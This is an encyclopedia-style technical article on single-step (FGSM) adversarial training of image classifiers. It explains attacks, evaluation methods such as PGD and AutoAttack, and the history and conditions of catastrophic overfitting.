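# Single-step adversarial training and catastrophic overfitting

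## Adversarial training and the one-step attack

Single-step adversarial training trains neural networks, mostly image classifiers, to resist small deliberate changes to their inputs. At every training step, an algorithm alters the images to fool the current network, which then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. The standard method searches for each alteration over many steps, and that search uses most of the computing time. The single-step version takes only one search step, which makes it several times faster, and much of the literature calls it fast adversarial training. However, the network's robustness sometimes vanishes within one pass through the training data, a collapse that researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

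### Adversarial examples and the allowed region

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave an early demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a pattern too faint for a person to see to a photograph, which caused GoogLeNet, an image classifier, to assign it to a different class.

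Adversarial training needs a precise definition of a "slight" change to an image. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Papers in this field rescale those values to run from 0 to 1, so the smallest possible change is 1/255. The usual rule lets an attacker change every value in the image at once, each by no more than a limit ε, called the radius. On CIFAR-10, the most common test set, the radius is usually 8/255.

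Let x be the image and δ the perturbation, which is the list of changes to the image's values. The allowed region S contains every δ whose largest entry, ignoring sign, is at most ε. This largest entry is called the L-infinity norm of δ, hence the name "L-infinity attack". The allowed perturbed images x + δ form a cube centred on x, with one dimension for each value in the image. The one-step attack has the form it does because leaving one pixel unchanged doesn't allow the attacker to change another by more.

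The cube only approximates the set of images that look the same to a person. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees moves it outside the cube, though anyone would still recognize what it shows.

### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the loss L(θ, x, y) small on average, where y is the correct label and the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the worst loss anywhere in the region around it:

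min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. This objective is attractive because it does not depend on a particular attack. If the inner maximum is close to zero for some image, no perturbation in the region fools the network on that image, whatever method an attacker uses to search for one.

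*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that the inner problem is NP-hard. For networks of realistic size, adversarial training therefore approximates the solution by running an attack and treating the δ it returns as the worst case. The loss at this δ can never exceed the true maximum, so training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the bound is loose when the attack is poor.

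Danskin's theorem gives the substitution some theoretical support. It implies that for smooth functions, finding the worst δ, holding it fixed and computing the weight update as usual gives a descent direction for the min-max objective. Real networks break the theorem's assumptions because they are not smooth everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily when they trained this way. The theorem does not guarantee a descent direction when δ is far from the worst case.

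### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The cheapest reasonable attack comes from pretending that the loss is a linear function of the image. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list with one number per colour value that gives how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Close to x,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. Each term contains a single δᵢ, and the limits do not interact, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. That gives

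δ = ε · sign(g), with a predicted rise in loss of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

and no other perturbation in the region does better on the linear approximation. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in their 2014 paper.

For an image with only three values, a gradient of (0.3, −0.1, 0.02) and ε = 8/255, the FGSM step is (+8, −8, +8)/255. The predicted rise in loss is 8/255 × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.02), or about 0.013. The third value moves as far as the first, although it contributes only a fifteenth as much to the rise. This is because the L-infinity rule limits each value separately, so moving the third value less would not let the first move further. If the limit were on the total length of δ, an attacker would put most of the change into the first value.

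A rise of 0.013 is harmless, but a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If the gradient entries had an average size of 0.01, the predicted rise in the loss would be about 0.96. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so a rise of that size cuts the probability by more than half. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples as the result of many tiny pixel changes whose combined effect grows with the number of pixels. Random noise of the same size does much less damage because its effects on the loss mostly cancel.

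For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Its error rate was 1.6%, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%. A deep network's loss is not linear, so how well FGSM works depends on how accurate its linear approximation of the loss is. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, a constant gradient throughout the allowed region is sufficient for FGSM to find the worst perturbation.

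### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) relies less on the linear approximation, because it takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The following version, for a radius ε, a step size α and K steps, is the one that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, use for training:

1. Set δ to zero, or draw each of its entries at random between −ε and ε.
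2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ.
3. Add α · sign(g) to δ.
4. Clip δ: any entry above ε becomes ε, and any entry below −ε becomes −ε.
5. Go back to step 2 until K steps are done, then return x + δ.

Most implementations also keep x + δ between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid image. The "projection" in the name is the clipping in step 4. The attack is called "descent" by convention, because it descends on the negative of the loss. PGD-10 is PGD with ten steps. With K = 1, α = ε and δ starting at zero, the algorithm is FGSM.

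In the three-value image, the gradient for the third value might flip from 0.02 to −0.05 after a first step of 2/255. FGSM would already have moved that value by +8/255, whereas PGD would have moved it by only 2/255 and would move it back on the next step. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of 2/255 inside a radius of 8/255. A value that starts unperturbed can therefore reach the edge of the region in four steps, leaving three for corrections.

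To test whether PGD comes close to the true maximum of the loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. This is decent evidence but not proof, and they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist that such a search would miss.

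### What the steps cost

Training compute is usually measured in forward-backward passes, each of which evaluates the network on a batch of images and then computes gradients. An ordinary training update takes one pass. A PGD-K update takes K passes to build the perturbation and one more to update the weights, for the total of K + 1 that *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives. An FGSM update takes two passes.

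The count somewhat overstates the computation an attack needs, because an attack step needs gradients only for the input, whereas an ordinary update needs them for all the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that an ordinary update takes roughly as much arithmetic as three forward passes, and an attack step roughly as much as two. By these figures, PGD-K training takes (2K + 3)/3 times as much computation as ordinary training. The training times of Shafahi and colleagues for wide residual networks fall between this estimate and the original count.

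| Training method | Forward-backward passes per update | Arithmetic, relative to ordinary training | Training time relative to ordinary training, from Shafahi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 1.7 | – |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 (CIFAR-100) |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.9 (CIFAR-10), 6.4 (CIFAR-100) |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 7.7 | – |

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplements more than twenty training methods in a single codebase, allowing a direct comparison of one-step and multi-step training. On CIFAR-10, 100 epochs (passes through the training set) took 1,996 seconds with one-step FGSM training and 6,954 seconds with multi-step PGD training, about three and a half times as long.

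### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack has altered them. An attack can miss an alteration that would fool the network, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack can tighten the bound. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a radius of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

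That network was reasonably robust by any of these measures. The gap can be far wider under gradient masking, when a network's gradients are misleading and weak attacks that follow them miss nearby adversarial examples. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports this in networks that had collapsed during one-step training, where robust accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86% while PGD-10 broke the same model.

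Papers on single-step training have commonly tested robustness with a much longer attack, PGD-50-10, which runs 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points. An image counts as robust only if none of the ten runs makes the model misclassify it. Wong and colleagues used steps of 2/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used steps of ε/4, which is also 2/255 when the radius ε is 8/255. The attack takes 500 passes per image, so running it on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes as many passes as a hundred epochs of ordinary training. It is therefore practical to run only once, at the end of training.

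Still, 500 passes with the same loss function can share a blind spot. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Multiply all of a network's output scores by a large constant and no prediction changes, but the network becomes so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. PGD then has nothing to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that stay the same for every model:

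- a version of PGD that starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, returning each time to the best point so far;
- the same algorithm with a loss that does not change when the output scores are rescaled, aimed at up to nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts as broken if any of AutoAttack's four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the full set on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one of them, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. A model from Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and one that Wong and colleagues had trained with single steps fell from 46.06% under PGD-50-10 to 43.21%. Some defences gave no real robustness. One scored 89.48% against the first attack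 alone and 0.00% against the full set. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as the minimum test that a new defence should face, not as a definitive one.

It has since become routine. Pan and Yao test every method with PGD-10, PGD-20, PGD-50, AutoAttack and a further suite called CR Attack, and their CIFAR-10 results suggest that a different kind of attack is a better test than more PGD steps. Going from 10 to 50 steps lowers the robust accuracy of most single-step methods by less than one point, and AutoAttack lowers it by roughly another five. AutoAttack can also reverse a ranking, as when FGSM-UAP leads NuAT by 55.8% to 54.6% under PGD-50 but trails it by 49.4% to 50.1% under AutoAttack. A robust accuracy therefore means little without the attack and the radius, and two figures are comparable only when both match.

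Most experiments use one of a few image datasets. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky created with Nair and Hinton, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes, so each has only 500 training images. SVHN contains house-number digits from street photographs, also 32 by 32 pixels, with 73,257 training and 26,032 test images in the TensorFlow catalogue. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Attacks on ImageNet usually have a smaller radius, such as 2/255 or 4/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version with 200 classes and 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels.

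## Early failures and the return of one-step training in 2020

One-step training is as old as the one-step attack. A few researchers had trained networks on adversarial examples before, but they found each example with a general-purpose optimizer that was too slow to run at every update. FGSM removed that obstacle. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train a network on the average of two losses, one for the clean image and one for the attacked image:

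½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(g), y)

Goodfellow et al. recomputed the FGSM images at every update, so the attack always targeted the current network. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, training on these images cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left it above 86%.

The result was encouraging, but the experiment tested robustness only with one-step attacks. The adversarially trained network also misclassified 19.6% of FGSM images built against an ordinary network, a slightly higher rate than for FGSM images built against the network itself. This was odd, because an attacker who can see a network's gradients should do better than one who has to use another network's.

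### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied one-step adversarial training to ImageNet. Their main runs used a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. At a radius of 16/255, training raised accuracy under this attack from 29.5% to 73.9% and reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. It barely helped against the multi-step version of the same attack. At 8/255, the trained network classified 3.0% of the images correctly, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network.

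A network trained with plain FGSM labelled 76.6% of clean test images correctly, but 88.7% of the images that FGSM had altered at 8/255. Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient of the loss, so the perturbation depends on that label. Because a single step is a simple transformation, the perturbation may carry a trace of the label that a network can learn to recognize and exploit. Kurakin and colleagues counted a label as leaked if the network classified the image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it did not.

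The gap disappeared when the attack ignored the true label or took many steps, which fits this explanation. Kurakin and colleagues also re-examined the 2014 MNIST network and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, too few to stand out among the errors the attack caused.

Other evidence fits this explanation less well. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect even when the attack did not use true labels, and that gradients at clean and altered images became slightly anti-correlated at some small radii. A step along the clean gradient may then lower the loss, so the network could score well without decoding anything.

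Label leaking also cannot be the main reason one-step training failed. The ImageNet network trained on least-likely-class steps showed no leaking, since its accuracy under attack stayed below its clean accuracy, but multi-step attacks still broke it. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on multi-step examples, saw no benefit, and suspected that they needed much larger networks.

### Failure at larger radii

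Mądry and colleagues got multi-step training to work the following year and compared it with FGSM training on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their FGSM-trained networks overfitted to the FGSM images, did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. They blamed label leaking and the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces. At smaller radii they considered FGSM a reasonable training attack, because the loss is often close to linear there and FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD. They did not give an upper limit for these radii, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion later put it at about 6/255 for a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

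Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, gave a more general account of the failure. One-step training replaces the worst loss in the region with the loss at the FGSM point:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x + ε · sign(g(θ)), y) ]

The notation g(θ) indicates that the gradient, and therefore the attack, depends on the weights. A flexible network can make this objective small either by being robust throughout the region or by having a loss surface that bends sharply close to each image. In the second case, the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the loss elsewhere in the region, so FGSM returns a harmless perturbation with a low loss even though the worst loss in the region is high. Tramèr and colleagues called this outcome a degenerate global minimum.

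The argument shows that such a solution exists, not that training will reach it. An ordinary weight update treats the perturbation as fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out in 2014 that the sign function's derivative is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent cannot account for how the attack changes with the weights. The update therefore does not directly reward misleading gradients.

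Measurements on Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network suggest that one-step adversarial training weakened the attack itself, as well as making the network resist it. On an ordinary network of the same design, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found. On the adversarially trained network, it reached 7%. That network's gradients were not unusually small, so a flat loss surface does not explain the difference. One-step images built against another network, Inception v4, fooled the adversarially trained network 36.3% of the time, compared with 26.6% for images built against the network itself. This is the oddity from 2014 on a larger scale. Images built against the adversarially trained network were also less effective on other networks.

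If the gradient misleads only close to the image, an attacker can move away before computing it. Tramèr and colleagues turned this idea into an attack called R+FGSM, which, with their usual settings, works as follows:

1. Move every value in the image by +ε/2 or −ε/2 at random.
2. Compute the gradient g at the new point.
3. Add (ε/2) · sign(g).

With the least-likely-class version of this attack at a radius of 16/256, the trained network's error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no noise reached only 58.3%, so a random first step was more effective against this network than a gradient step.

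The random step helped much less in training. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM images, and its accuracy was above 90% against R+FGSM but 18.0% against PGD-20. As a remedy, they took some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the trained network could not influence. This improved resistance to attacks transferred from other networks, but attackers with access to the trained network's gradients could still break it.

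### Free adversarial training

By 2019 PGD training was the standard method, and its cost was the main complaint. Shafahi and colleagues reduced the cost by noticing that one backward pass can produce the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the input together. Their "free" adversarial training works like this:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to a batch of images and run one forward-backward pass.
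2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Add ε · sign(g) to δ, using the input gradient from the same pass, and clip δ to the allowed region.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the batch has had m passes, then move to the next batch and keep δ.

Repeating each batch m times lets the attack build up over several steps. Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation the same as in ordinary training. However, the network then trains on the same images many times in a row, which lowers clean accuracy when m is large.

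On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network trained with free training (m = 8) reached 46.33% accuracy at 8/255 under PGD-20 with ten restarts, compared with 45.53% for PGD-7 training. Free training took 785 minutes, PGD-7 training 5,418 and ordinary training 780. On ImageNet at 4/255, free training reached 31.8% under PGD-100, compared with 36.3% for PGD-2 training, which took about three and a half times as long.

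### The random start

The success of free training was puzzling because each of its attack steps is an FGSM step of full size ε, and FGSM training was supposed to fail. Wong and colleagues thought the difference was that free training never resets δ, so each new batch starts with a perturbation made for other images. There is little reason to expect that perturbation to be a good attack on the new images, so they guessed that the benefit came from starting somewhere other than zero.

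Their method, FGSM-RS, drops the repeated batches and runs a single step of PGD from a random start. It draws each entry of δ uniformly between −ε and ε, computes the gradient g at x + δ, adds α · sign(g) to δ, and clips the result to the allowed region. Each update still takes only two forward-backward passes.

Wong and colleagues compared several starting points and step sizes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested the networks with PGD-50-10. All the networks in the table are ResNet-18s trained with the same speed-ups.

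| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-50-10 at 8/255 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, start from previous batch's δ, step 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM-RS, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM-RS, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM-RS, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
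| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The results supported this guess. Starting the attack from a leftover perturbation worked nearly as well as starting from fresh noise, while starting from zero produced networks with no robustness. Clean accuracy did not reveal the failure, since the two networks that scored 0.00% under attack had some of the highest clean accuracies in the table. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

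Tramèr and colleagues had also used a random start, so the details of the noise must matter. With ε = 8/255, R+FGSM moves each value up or down by 4/255 twice, so every value ends at −8/255, 0 or +8/255. With FGSM-RS, values can also end in between. With a step of 10/255 and a positive gradient, a value that starts at −6/255 ends at 4/255, while one that starts at 1/255 goes past the limit and is clipped to 8/255. A step of 16/255 carries every value to the edge, so the attack produces only corners of the cube, as plain FGSM does.

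To find out which change mattered, Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 with every combination of noise and step size, using ten random seeds for each. The original R+FGSM averaged 34.6% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, so the outcome depended heavily on the seed. Uniform noise alone raised the average to 72.9%. A full-size step alone did not help (26.5%), but the two together gave 86.2% with a standard deviation below one point. Wong and colleagues thought training requires perturbations from the whole region, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed the benefit to the perturbations being smaller on average.

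Given the earlier failures, PGD-50-10 might also have been missing successful attacks. Wong and colleagues therefore checked two small MNIST networks with mixed-integer linear programming, which can prove whether any perturbation in the allowed region changes the label. At ε = 0.1, the solver proved the FGSM-RS network robust on 96.8% of test images and the PGD-trained network robust on 96.7%. Gradient masking cannot explain these scores, because the proof does not rely on gradients.

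This result covers only a third of the training radius, however. At ε = 0.3 the problem was too large to solve, so the evidence is again accuracy under a PGD attack, which was 88.8% for FGSM-RS and 89.9% for PGD training. MNIST is also an unusually easy case. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding each pixel to black or white makes MNIST networks about as robust as adversarial training does.

### Where the speed came from

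Wong and colleagues reported that FGSM-RS reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes on a single graphics card, where earlier work had needed 10 hours with free training and 80 hours with PGD. Most of that reduction came from two techniques they borrowed from DAWNBench, a competition for training networks quickly, rather than from the one-step attack. A cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back, lets a network converge in far fewer epochs. Mixed-precision arithmetic does many of the calculations with 16-bit numbers, which newer graphics cards process faster. Both techniques work with any attack, and Wong and colleagues applied them to all three training methods.

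| Method, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original set-up | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, original set-up | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD-7, with speed-ups | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, with speed-ups | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| FGSM-RS, with speed-ups | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

PGD-7 training became about 280 times faster with no change to the attack. Fewer epochs account for a factor of 20 and faster epochs for a factor of 14. Part of the speedup per epoch must come from using a much narrower network than the original runs did. Mixed precision probably contributed less, since on ImageNet it cut the time for FGSM-RS by 17% and for free training by 26%.

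Replacing seven attack steps with one then reduced the time by a further factor of 2.8. Each epoch took about a quarter as long, as expected with two passes instead of eight, but FGSM-RS needed 15 epochs where PGD-7 needed 10. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, found a similar speedup when they used the same schedule for both methods. They limited the length of δ instead of its largest entry, and 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 took 2.9 hours with one step and 9.1 hours with seven.

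The ImageNet comparison also mixes the effect of the training method with that of engineering speedups. At 2/255, FGSM-RS reached 43.4% robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 in 12 hours, and free training reached 43.3% in 52 hours. Mixed precision alone would have cut free training to 39 hours. FGSM-RS also trained on smaller images in the early epochs, which free training did not. When Wong and colleagues gave free training all the same techniques and computing time at 4/255, its robust accuracy fell from 31.1% to 27.8%. They had not tuned it for the new schedule, and they warned against concluding that free training could not benefit from these techniques.

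### The comparison with PGD training

Wong and colleagues described FGSM-RS as being as effective as PGD training, but in their own CIFAR-10 table, its best version reached 46.06% robust accuracy, compared with 50.69% for PGD-7 training with the same speed-ups. FGSM-RS was therefore 4.6 points less robust, though it trained between five and six times faster. The claim does hold against the 45.8% published by Mądry and colleagues, but that result came from a different network, an older training schedule and a weaker test attack.

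Andriushchenko and Flammarion found nearly the same gap at 8/255 under PGD-50-10. Averaged over five seeds, PGD-10 training reached 50.5% robust accuracy, and FGSM-RS reached 45.6% even with early stopping to guard against collapse. They also found that the random start shifts the radius at which training fails but does not prevent failure. FGSM-RS with the recommended step size worked up to a radius of 9/255, and at 10/255 its robust accuracy was 0%. At 16/255, early stopping preserved some robustness, but FGSM-RS still trailed PGD-10 training by 22.2% to 30.7%.

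On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues compared FGSM-RS only with free training, so the table contains no multi-step result. Shafahi and colleagues had trained a PGD-2 network with the same architecture, which scored 36.4% at 4/255 under a 50-step PGD attack. FGSM-RS scored 30.3% under a similar attack. The PGD-2 network took 174 hours to train on older hardware, so few groups would have chosen it. Goodwin and colleagues also found one-step training less robust than seven-step training against larger perturbations, but more robust against small ones.

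The gap between one-step training and PGD training has lasted. In Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark on CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS averages 43.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, free training 44.3%, and PGD training with weight averaging 50.5%. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights, and the benchmark also applies it to the one-step methods. Across three seeds, FGSM-RS has a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with about 0.2 each for free training and PGD training.

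## How robustness collapses during training

Catastrophic overfitting shows up clearly when researchers test the network with both FGSM and PGD attacks after every epoch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this for a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At first the two attacks were almost equally effective, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times that under FGSM. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Within the same epoch, the gradient at an image stopped indicating the gradient at nearby points.

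Training minimises the loss on FGSM images, so the jump in FGSM accuracy looks like sudden progress and the collapse is easy to miss. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal it either, so anyone choosing a network by training loss and clean accuracy could easily pick a collapsed one.

One warning sign of the collapse can be measured without running a second attack. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, divided the loss on FGSM images by the loss on the same images before the attack. A working attack raises the loss, so this ratio should be above 1. When they trained a small network on MNIST with FGSM, the ratio rose, then decayed, and dropped below 1 after about 2,000 updates. From then on, FGSM made the images easier for the network to classify. With PGD training, the ratio rose and levelled off.

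However, a ratio above 1 does not prove that training is healthy. Wang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training*, trained two CIFAR-10 networks that both ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50-10. The FGSM-RS network correctly classified 78.6% of clean images and 99.6% of FGSM images, the reversal that Vivek and Babu's ratio would detect. The plain FGSM network correctly classified 93.2% of clean images but only 31.7% of FGSM images, so its ratio would have looked normal.

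### A definition that a log can settle

"Sudden" and "near zero" leave room for argument, so Pan defines a collapse by three conditions on the per-epoch validation results:

- PGD-10 accuracy falls by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch;
- it stays below 10% for the next three epochs;
- FGSM accuracy remains above 30%.

The first condition excludes slow declines, and the second excludes brief dips. The third excludes runs in which the network gives every image the same label, which sometimes happens on SVHN at large radii. Pan's own FGSM run easily meets the definition, with PGD-10 accuracy falling from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Across three seeds of a 100-epoch schedule, the collapse occurred between epochs 19 and 21.

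These thresholds suit CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, PGD-7 training reached only about 26% robust accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so a network at that level cannot lose 30 points. The definition also depends on the validation images being representative. In one of Pan's runs, which used a more elaborate one-step method, the network still had 59% validation accuracy under PGD-10 at the end of training, but its test accuracy was 25.6% under PGD-50 and less than 8% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes this to the network memorising the validation distribution, which is hard to reconcile with a split that keeps the validation images out of training.

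Per-epoch results are much better at recording a collapse than at predicting one. Rising variance and autocorrelation often precede abrupt changes in other systems, but Pan found them in the curves before only 3 of 11 collapses. A widening gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is no better as a predictor, since healthy runs can have gaps of 15 points. More frequent measurements do reveal a short warning period of a few hundred batches.

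### What makes collapse likelier

A larger radius makes collapse more likely because the single step relies on the gradient over a longer distance. In 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found limits of 6/255 for plain FGSM and 9/255 for FGSM-RS. FGSM-RS collapsed at a smaller radius on SVHN. At 8/255, both it and plain FGSM averaged below 0.1% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 52.1% for PGD-10 training.

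Step size matters in a similar way. Wong and colleagues varied the step size of FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 while keeping the radius at 8/255. Robust accuracy improved as the step size grew to 10/255 but collapsed at step sizes above 11/255. The best step size is therefore very close to those that fail, and a small change elsewhere in the training recipe could plausibly make it fail too.

The results in *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) are consistent with the limit of 9/255 for FGSM-RS, although the paper says the method fails at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. FGSM-RS had 46.08% robust accuracy after training at 8/255 and 0% after training at 12/255. The apparent conflict is probably only a matter of wording. A real one would be surprising, because both groups used the same architecture, a cyclic learning rate and 30 epochs.

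FGSM-RS fails at 8/255 when training lasts longer. Wang and colleagues doubled the length to 60 epochs, still with a cyclic learning rate, and the network collapsed. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) ran FGSM-RS with 25 seeds on a 100-epoch schedule, stopping each run when it collapsed, and no run got past epoch 70.

| FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Learning rate | Planned epochs | Outcome |
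|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Cyclic | 30 | 46.06% under PGD-50-10 |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | Cyclic | 30 | 45.10% under PGD-50-10 |
| de Jorge and colleagues | Cyclic | 30 | 46.08% under PGD-50-10 |
| Wang and colleagues | Cyclic | 60 | 0.00% under PGD-50-10 |
| Li and colleagues | Step-wise | 100 | All 25 runs collapsed by epoch 70 |
| Wang and colleagues | Step-wise | 200 | 0.07% under PGD-50-10 |

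Even a 30-epoch run can collapse, as one reported by Li and colleagues did around epoch 26. FGSM-RS thus succeeded in 2020 partly because of the short schedule that made it fast.

The effect of the learning rate is harder to separate from the effect of training length. Li and colleagues think collapse is more likely when the learning rate is small, and the late collapse in their 30-epoch run fits this, because a cyclic schedule ends with small rates. But a small rate is not necessary, at least for plain FGSM, which Wang and colleagues saw collapse at epoch 19, before either schedule in their paper had begun to lower the rate.

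Wang and colleagues also suspect that CIFAR-100 is more prone to collapse than CIFAR-10 because it has fewer images per class. Their evidence comes from a one-step method by Kim, Lee and Lee, which shrinks each perturbation to the smallest size that fools the network. On the 60-epoch schedule, the method kept 38.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but fell to 0.03% on CIFAR-100. This evidence is weak, because the same method did not collapse over 200 epochs on CIFAR-100 with a step-wise learning rate.

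### Contradictory results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that even plain FGSM training did not collapse at radii of 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM-RS lost its robustness after about three epochs and finished at 0.1% accuracy under PGD-50-10, while plain FGSM reached 20.6%. This reversed the usual order of the two methods. On CIFAR-10, collapse had begun only at larger radii when training used a random start.

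De Jorge and colleagues later ran the same comparison at 6/255 and got the opposite result, with 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.5% for FGSM-RS. The training set-ups must have differed somewhat, since plain FGSM's clean accuracy at 2/255 was 61.7% in the earlier paper and 54.7% in the later one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat their ImageNet runs with other seeds, and de Jorge and colleagues report no spread for their ImageNet results. Most likely, 6/255 is close to the limit for both methods on ImageNet, so seeds and settings decide which one fails. The conflicting results are therefore weak evidence that a random start does harm.

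### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks can also lose robustness slowly. In long runs, robust accuracy drifts downwards on the test set but stays higher on the training set, much as in ordinary overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this in 2020 and called it robust overfitting. The similar name is misleading because a catastrophically overfitted network also loses robustness on its training images, where Wong and colleagues found that PGD accuracy drops to 0%.

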